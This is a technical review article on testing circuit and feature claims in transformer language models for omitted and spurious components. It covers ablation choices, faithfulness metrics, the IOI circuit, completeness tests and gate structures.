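# Checking Claimed Circuits and Features in Neural Networks for Missing and Spurious Parts

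## What a claim about a circuit or a feature says, and the two ways it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The field's findings are mostly claims about parts of a network, such as circuits and features. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce some behaviour, and a feature is an internal signal for some property of the input. A claim about either can be wrong by leaving out something that belongs or including something that does not.

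### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention block and an MLP block. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token position separately.) Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. For the token at position *i*, layer *l* does this:

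h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here *a* is the output of the attention block and *f* is the output of the MLP block. The running total *h* is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads the results of earlier layers from the sum. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

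An attention block has several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Where the query and key match well, the head takes the value stored there, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this literature studies, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

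Every component (any part that one can intervene on separately) adds its output to one shared sum, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. Researchers therefore draw the network as a computational graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Dividing the network more finely, into single neurons or token positions, would give many more.

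### Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

A circuit is a subgraph of that graph, together with the claim that it produces a stated behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for networks that classify images, with features as the nodes and the weights between them as the edges. Work on language models has mostly used whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which are coarser than features.

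Rai and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that humans can interpret and that the network's activations (its internal values on a given input) encode. For example, the activations for the token "dog" might encode the features "animal" and "pet". Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They took features to be directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

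A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum over a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is active on the input, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the *f* values to zero on any one input, in the hope that each of the few active units will stand for something recognisable. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* observes that early papers did not distinguish the property of the input (the feature) from the internal representation (the latent). The distinction matters because a latent exists as soon as training ends, but the claim that latent 4,012 represents "dog" is a hypothesis that may be false.

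### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a reference value so that it no longer carries its normal information. The reference value may be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input.

Activation patching is more targeted than setting a component to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations on that prompt carry the facts that the text is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting a component to zero does damage if the component handles any of these. Activation patching uses a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, "The Louvre is in", and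 copies activations between the two runs. The Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one.

Suppose the score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and that it is +4 on the clean prompt, about the Colosseum, and −4 on the corrupted prompt, about the Louvre (the numbers in this example are invented). In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt but replaces the output of one MLP block with the value saved from the Colosseum run. If the score rises from −4 to +2, that single patch has restored 6 of the 8 points between the two runs. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the block's output with the value from the Louvre run. The score might then fall only from +4 to +3.

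The two seemingly contradictory results are consistent because denoising tests whether the patched value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the normal value is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If components A and B work like an OR gate, so that either is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. If they work like an AND gate, so that both are needed, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect. A search that uses only one direction will therefore miss real components in any model that has both arrangements.

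Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. In the landmark example, a head that detects the language of the text has the same output in both runs, so patching misses it. Finding it would require a second prompt in another language, such as the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

### What a claim contains

A circuit claim includes a behaviour, a way of measuring it and a set of inputs, as well as a list of heads. In one of the examples that Conmy and colleagues discuss, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the measure is the probability on 18 and higher minus the probability on 17 and lower. A claim about sentences on wars doesn't cover how the model compares prices. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a September 2026 preprint by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, defines a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct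 answer to each, and a measure of success. It also ties every circuit to a patching setting, since a circuit only yields an output once someone has decided what to put in place of everything outside it.

The next part of the claim is the list of components, which Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write as a mask with a 1 for each component that is causally relevant and a 0 for each one that isn't. The notation is convenient but slightly misleading, because a head that accounts for half of the effect and one that accounts for a hundredth of it both get a 1.

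Connections are the part that people most often skip. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a chosen component, including edges that nobody claimed. The preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) reports accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 with only the selected edges of a core circuit in place, and between 0.51 and 0.99 with all outgoing edges of the same components. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly faithful because of connections that are not in the claim.

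Finally, a claim usually gives each component a role, and the role can be wrong even when the component belongs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Induction heads were already known for finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it, but in the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied, they mainly pointed to the position of a repeated name. An explanation that assumed their usual role would have been wrong even though it included the right heads.

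A feature claim similarly consists of a property, a signal for it (a neuron, a direction or a latent), a range of inputs over which the two occur together, and often a statement about how later parts of the network use the signal. Olah and colleagues claimed that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. They offered seven arguments, some based on real and synthetic images, others on the weights leading into the units and on the later units that use them, but they acknowledged that the units might in rare cases fire for something else.

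### False positives and false negatives

A claim about a circuit or a feature can include parts or cases that do not belong (over-inclusion, or false positives) or leave out ones that do (under-inclusion, or false negatives). For a feature, a false positive is an input on which the signal fires although the property is absent, and a false negative is an input that has the property but on which the signal does not fire. For a circuit, the errors are edges (or components) wrongly included or left out.

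Say the true circuit has 10 edges. A researcher claims a circuit of 12, of which 8 are right. The claim then contains 4 false positives and misses 2 edges, and two fractions sum this up:

- precision = correct edges claimed / all edges claimed = 8/12 ≈ 0.67
- recall = correct edges claimed / all true edges = 8/10 = 0.80

Checking a claim requires both precision and recall. Claiming the whole network gives a recall of 1 but a precision close to zero, while claiming a single correct edge gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1. Plain accuracy would be useless here because, in a graph of 32,000 edges, the claim above classifies 99.98% of them correctly, and a claim that no edge belongs to the circuit would still reach 99.97%.

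In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows which edges truly belong to a circuit, because training produces weights but no list of what each edge does. Researchers have therefore often compared their results with a circuit found earlier by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored their automated search method, ACDC, this way. On the task about years, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. This shows only that the two methods agree, and Conmy and colleagues call such measures imperfect. If the manual circuit lacks a true edge and a better method finds it, the edge counts as a false positive. *IBCircuit* (2026) still sorts nodes by whether they appear in the "canonical" circuit of previous work.

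Errors can be counted more reliably on networks whose circuits are known because someone built them in. The preprint *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 16 such networks from the InterpBench benchmark, missed edges made up between 72% and 81% of all errors for each of three discovery methods. These are small synthetic transformers, so the proportion may not hold for other networks. When a network's circuits aren't known in advance, the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers intervene on the claimed circuit, or on the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies.

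### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example for such tests is a circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. The measure is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

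A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections, so that its direct influence can be distinguished from influence that passes through other heads. The table lists the heads by layer and number, both counted from zero.

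| Group | Heads | Position | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Subject's second mention | Look back to the first mention and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the subject's first mention | Copy information about the subject onto this token |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Subject's second mention | Use that information to produce the same duplication signal by another route |
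| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Read the duplication signal and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Take over the copying when the name movers are absent |

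The table omits the MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left them running normally throughout. The blocks still matter to the task, since knocking out every one after the first lowers the average logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. The claim is about which heads perform the task while the rest of the model stays in place.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the IOI circuit, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which later work has largely kept. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model does when the heads outside the circuit are ablated. The IOI circuit reached 87% of the full model's score of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. A faithful circuit can still have missing parts. If a model has two identical chains of heads, either of which is enough for the task, a circuit with only one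 of them is perfectly faithful but lacks half of the mechanism. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that the model uses. The test for this removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. A circuit is minimal if it has no spurious parts, meaning that removing any component makes a difference, either in the intact circuit or after certain others are removed. The IOI circuit did well on much of this but failed the hardest completeness tests.

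The 26-head circuit also leaves out cases. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. With averages as the reference values, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Errors are rare (225 among 26,000 prompts in one test set), so this failure barely affects an average score. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted combinations of head and token position, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

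## Fixing the claim, the replacement values and the measure before testing

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues tested it. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, kept each circuit head only at the token position named in the claim, and compared average logit differences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied this procedure in ways that all seem reasonable, and the score changed greatly. In one version, the median was well over 100%. They also compared the procedures of seven published studies and found no two alike. A researcher who tries several procedures and reports the best score learns little about the circuit, so it is better to settle the procedure before testing.

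### The unit

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating one of its edges changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unclaimed edges instead, the score rose substantially. The version closest to the claim, which used both the stated edges and the stated token positions, had a median well over 100%. For other circuits, testing whole heads can make the circuit look better than testing edges would, because it keeps outgoing edges that nobody claimed.

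Ignoring token positions consistently lowered the IOI circuit's score. Positions also had a large effect on the scores of the docstring circuit, a set of heads in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its scores were low when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the claimed positions, which suggests that its heads are also important at other positions. They advise testing edges if the claim is about edges, and positions if it names positions. By the same reasoning, a claim about SAE latents needs interventions on latents, since a head's output can contain many of them.

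Even the way a researcher groups the parts can change the result. In a LessWrong forum post, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which node A does the whole task while two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Setting either of these two nodes to zero ruins the answer, so each looks indispensable. But if the researcher treats the pair as a single node, removing it changes nothing.

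### The reference value

Suppose a head outputs 8 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half, and later layers use the difference to tell two kinds of prompt apart. (These are invented numbers, and a real head outputs a vector.) The three usual reference values do different things to it:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. This removes the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but also the 10 or so that later layers receive on every prompt.
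- Mean ablation replaces it with 10. This removes the difference and keeps what the prompts have in common, although the head never actually outputs 10.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, so 8 or 12. Both are normal values, but half the time the head now signals the wrong kind of prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the prompt as a different one or puts them in a state that never arose in training. Replacing a head's output with 0 can cause spoofing because 0 is far from anything the head produces, and an average can cause it by falling between the normal values. Resampling uses a value the head does produce, but that value may indicate one kind of prompt while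 the outputs of the intact heads indicate the other.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows how large the effect of spoofing can be. Miller and colleagues tested it in Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using three possible sports. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages, accuracy fell to about a third, the level expected from guessing. When they resampled the activations from another prompt instead, accuracy fell to 0%, because the model answered for the athlete in that prompt, who always played a different sport.

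To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, Li and Janson replaced components with the constant that harms the model's output least, a method they call optimal ablation. This constant contains no information about the prompt, so it deletes as much information as zero does. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of that with resampling and 33.0% of that with averages. They attribute the remaining loss under those three methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the harm from zeroing a typical component is not evidence that the task needs it.

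Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, that zero is the strictest test because it removes everything, whereas other reference values often keep traces of the original input. When they tested well-known circuits this way, performance fell to near random. Their objection applies more strongly to resampling from a paired prompt, which shares most of its words with the original, than to averaging over many prompts, which can preserve only what those prompts share. A circuit can also fail the zero test only because it lacks a constant that the rest of the model normally supplies. This may be why *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that good performance required more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

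Whether such constants belong in the circuit depends on the claim. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose exact mechanism is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from known instructions. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that edge breaks the model, but resampling it has no effect. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, and three automated search methods based on resampling failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the edges that matter under resampling, and had all three methods ablate edges, each method recovered it perfectly. For IOI, they recommend using zeros as replacement values if the circuit should include whatever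 makes the model produce a name at all, and averages if the claim is only about which name it chooses.

The prompts that supply the replacement values should also be chosen before testing. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that these prompts largely define the task. If the replacement prompt swaps a name for a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. When the replacement values are averages, the number of prompts should be set too, because in tests by Miller and colleagues the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. The averages should come from prompts outside the test set. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes computing such averages over prompts of different lengths by lining the prompts up from the final token.

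Mean ablation, which replaces the parts outside the claim with their averages, is also a fairly easy test to pass. Causal scrubbing is more demanding because it requires that any part outside the claim can take any value from its normal range without affecting the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early trials even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

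### The measure

The three common measures can disagree about the same output. Say the model gives "Mary" a logit of 18, "John" 15 and "them" 14, and the circuit gives them 17, 14 and 17.5. The logit difference between the two names is 3 in both cases, so by that measure the circuit is perfect. But its top answer is "them", so it fails on accuracy unless the researcher only lets it choose between the names. KL divergence compares the whole probability distributions:

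KL = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) / q(token)]

Here *p* is the model's probability for a token, *q* is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If these three tokens were the entire vocabulary, it would be about 0.85.

Yu and colleagues prefer accuracy to raw logit difference and KL divergence, because a few extreme prompts can dominate an average of raw logit differences, and KL divergence penalises a circuit for changes in tokens unrelated to the task. But accuracy against the correct answer rewards a circuit for being right where the model is wrong. If the aim is to explain the model, the circuit's choice should be compared with the model's own. Accuracy also misses any change too small to alter the top choice, so it makes sense to report a second measure beside it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports both KL divergence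 and accuracy.

Scores on any of these scales are hard to interpret without knowing what a fully ablated model would score. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a normalised formula:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here *m* is the measure, *C* the circuit, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The formula is now common, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it with averages as the reference values.

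The score can exceed 1. Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 5.0. The circuit then scores (5.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 1.5. This could happen if the circuit left out heads like the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit in the full model. A score of 1.5 isn't better than 1, because the circuit's logit difference is 1.5 above the full model's. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.0 would be equally far below the full model's and would score 0.5.

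MIB handles this by reporting two numbers, each calculated over circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, so overshooting improves the score. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which counts overshooting as error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the second when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

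Zhang and colleagues have since used this formula to score four IOI circuits under three reference values. One of the circuits is the 26-head circuit, and the other three come from the automated methods ACDC, EAP-IG (which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients) and Edge Pruning (which trains a mask over the edges).

| Circuit | Averages | Resampling | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
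| By hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The results confirm that faithfulness depends heavily on the reference value. This choice also reverses the ranking of search methods in this table, where the Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 with averages and the closest with resampling. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) credits Miller and colleagues with showing that such a reversal can happen, but they did not report one. The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because Zhang and colleagues had picked the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resampling. Despite scoring 1.002, the Edge Pruning circuit reproduced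 only 17.6% of the model's errors.

Some conclusions depend less on the reference value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding backup heads in the IOI circuit, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753 depending on the reference value, while the paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974. Other recent preprints also vary the reference value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the intervention.

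### The prompts

A search through tens of thousands of edges will find some that help only on the prompts it used, so the resulting circuit needs to be tested on new prompts. Mueller and colleagues provide separate prompts for finding circuits, tuning the method and testing, and they keep one test set private. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues also kept the replacement prompts separate, because a circuit could otherwise fit its test through those too.

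The averaging method also affects the score. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit also scored higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence than when it came second. An average near 100% can therefore include large errors in both directions.

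uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst of these errors. They tested the IOI and docstring circuits along with the greater-than circuit, which handles the task about the years of a war. For each, they ran a million pairs of a test prompt and a replacement prompt and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. In one version they kept the original pairing, where for IOI only the names differ. In the other, any test prompt could go with any replacement prompt.

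| Circuit | Original pairs: mean | Original pairs: 99th percentile | Original pairs: maximum | Any pairs: mean | Any pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst free pairs. The IOI circuit matched the model less reliably, and with the original pairs its worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one bad case, Jacob gives someone a necklace after he and Stephen have had fun at a house. The model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit continues with "Jacob".

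uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairs on the grounds that the claimed IOI mechanism doesn't use the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the claim, but it also invites more spoofing. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement was the same prompt with an argument called "file", and each time the circuit answered "file". The results with the original pairs are harder to dismiss.

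The IOI circuit did especially badly on free pairs when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that heads outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the mechanism. They took 137 prompts on which an extended circuit reproduced the model's wrong answers and replaced the information from the object with that from "snack". This restored the correct name on 107. They could not tell which property of the object was responsible.

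Finding bad cases reliably takes a reasonably large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent draws are enough for the sample's 96th percentile to be an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. They calculate that 31,236 draws are enough to set an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with a much narrower margin and 99.9% probability.

### What to write down before testing

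- The behaviour and the inputs it covers, and whether the circuit must also supply what is constant across them.
- The unit of ablation, any token positions, and the parts of the model that will keep running normally, such as the MLP blocks.
- The reference value, the prompts it comes from and how they pair with the test prompts, plus a second reference value for comparison.
- Whether the test ablates the circuit or its complement, and whether it starts from the clean or the corrupted prompt.
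- The measure, the order of averaging and the score of the fully ablated model.
- The prompts for finding and for testing, and the groups to report separately, including those the model gets wrong.
- The result that would count against the claim.

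## Testing for omitted components

A test of faithfulness only asks whether the listed parts are enough, so it cannot reveal a redundant path. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right name, and a researcher's circuit lists only A. The model's average logit difference is 3 (an invented number). It is still 3 with B ablated, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Ablating A in the full model changes nothing either, and someone who looked only at that result might conclude that A is irrelevant. The omission becomes visible when the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model and compares the two:

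| | Circuit listing only A | Full model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. Let C be the circuit, M the full model and K any set of components from the circuit. F is the average logit difference, and C \ K means the circuit with the components in K ablated as well. Then:

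incompleteness(K) = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

The circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K. When K is empty, the score is the ordinary faithfulness gap. In the example above, K = {A} gives a score of |0 − 3| = 3.

Testing every K is infeasible. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and at one second per subset the test would take more than two years. Each further component doubles the number, so the 402-edge circuit that ACDC found for IOI has about 10¹²¹ subsets. Testing only small subsets can miss an omitted component. If three heads can each do the task alone and the circuit lists two of them, the test detects the missing head only when both listed heads are removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the search over combinations as an NP problem, a label that researchers often use loosely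 for problems with no known fast general solution.

Wang and colleagues chose K, the set of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn (all the name movers, for example), and ran a greedy search for subsets that left a large gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. The first two methods found only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so removing a few particular heads from both could make the circuit behave very differently from the model.

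The greedy search starts with an empty set K, draws ten random heads from those still in the circuit, and adds one of them to K before drawing again. Wang and colleagues say the search aims to maximise the incompleteness score, but their printed algorithm chooses each head by how much its removal changes the circuit's own score. It uses the incompleteness score only at the end, to keep the five sets with the highest scores from ten runs. A search that compared the circuit with the model at every step might find larger gaps between them.

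These sets are evidence that the circuit is missing something, but they don't identify the missing part. Wang and colleagues could not interpret mixtures such as the set containing a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. A researcher who finds a bad K can remove it from the model and look for heads outside the circuit whose effect on the output has grown. Researchers can also search with several heads ablated at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* recovered the IOI backup heads much better this way than with single ablations.

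The easier versions of the test are worth running because they can expose an incomplete circuit that scores well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit had left out heads that could take over. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

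### Running the model without the circuit

The version of the test that takes the least compute uses a single K, the whole circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit, runs its complement (everything else in the model), and checks whether the behaviour survives. In the example with two heads, the complement of {A} contains B and still scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete. Chen and colleagues use this version on the grounds that a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable answer.

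If the behaviour disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because ablating many components damages most behaviours, even those in which the components have no special role. The researcher should therefore also ablate random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers, and check that this damages the behaviour much less.

Random sets are just as useful when scoring the circuit itself. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question. They score it by its distance from the model:

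NDF = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)| , 1 )

Here *q* is the question, *q′* is a corrupted version of it, and *L* is a measure of performance, such as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 with the original question and −0.16 with the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual normalised formula gives this circuit about 2.2, but NDF gives it 0 because its score is further from the model's original score than the corrupted run's score is. Because NDF can't be negative, bad circuits average above 0 across many questions if any of their scores land near the model's by chance. The right baseline is therefore the average NDF of random circuits of the same size.

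Random selections of edges can be a hard baseline to beat. Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, on astronomy questions from the MMLU benchmark. The circuits that EAP-IG found did no better than random selections until they had about 100,000 edges. But Wu and Barez also sampled many candidate circuits and found some with only around 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) that recovered roughly 60% of the model's performance on an average MMLU question. EAP-IG had apparently left out edges that a good small circuit needs. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noisy gradients and partly to scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges act in combination.

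When the complement still performs the task, the researcher can find out which part is responsible by keeping the circuit ablated and also removing the complement's edges one group at a time, grouped by layer or by estimated importance. If removing one group destroys the behaviour, that group contains something the circuit lacks. Two groups might each contain a path that is enough by itself, in which case removing either one alone has no effect, so it is safer to remove the groups cumulatively as well.

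### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues trace most incompleteness to arrangements like that of A and B, which behave as an OR gate. They treat a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate and illustrate each one with a tiny transformer in which two heads feed a single unit. Each head outputs 1 when it is on, except that the second head of the ADDER outputs 1.5. The unit's output is then:

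| Gate | Both heads on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that noising one input at a time misses an OR gate, while denoising one at a time misses an AND gate. Both methods detect an ADDER, because each input changes its output regardless of the other.

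Most search methods use noising, but they differ in how many inputs to an OR gate they miss. EAP, an earlier relative of EAP-IG, estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact, so it misses both inputs. ACDC tests each edge with the edges it has already rejected left out. It discards the first input it tests, since removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the second, so the order of the search determines which input it keeps. Edge Pruning also keeps one, because a circuit with neither would be unfaithful and a circuit with both would be larger than necessary. Which one it keeps depends on the starting values of its mask.

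Which test catches a missing input depends on the type of gate. A circuit that lacks one input to an AND gate fails the faithfulness test because the gate stays off, but it passes the complement test because removing the other input from the full model is enough to break the gate. A circuit that lacks one input to an OR gate passes the faithfulness test because the other input turns the gate on, but it fails the complement test because the missing input still turns the gate on after the circuit is removed from the full model. Both tests catch a missing input to an ADDER gate. Neither test can therefore replace the other, and a circuit that passes both is less likely to be missing an entire input to any of the three kinds of gate.

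Chen and colleagues run noising and denoising in parallel and combine the results to find all three kinds of gate. For ACDC, they add the changes in KL divergence from the two directions and keep an edge if the total exceeds a threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they train two masks and average them, because the two objectives can interfere when one mask is trained on both. They then assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDERs. This requires the two circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like AND edges.

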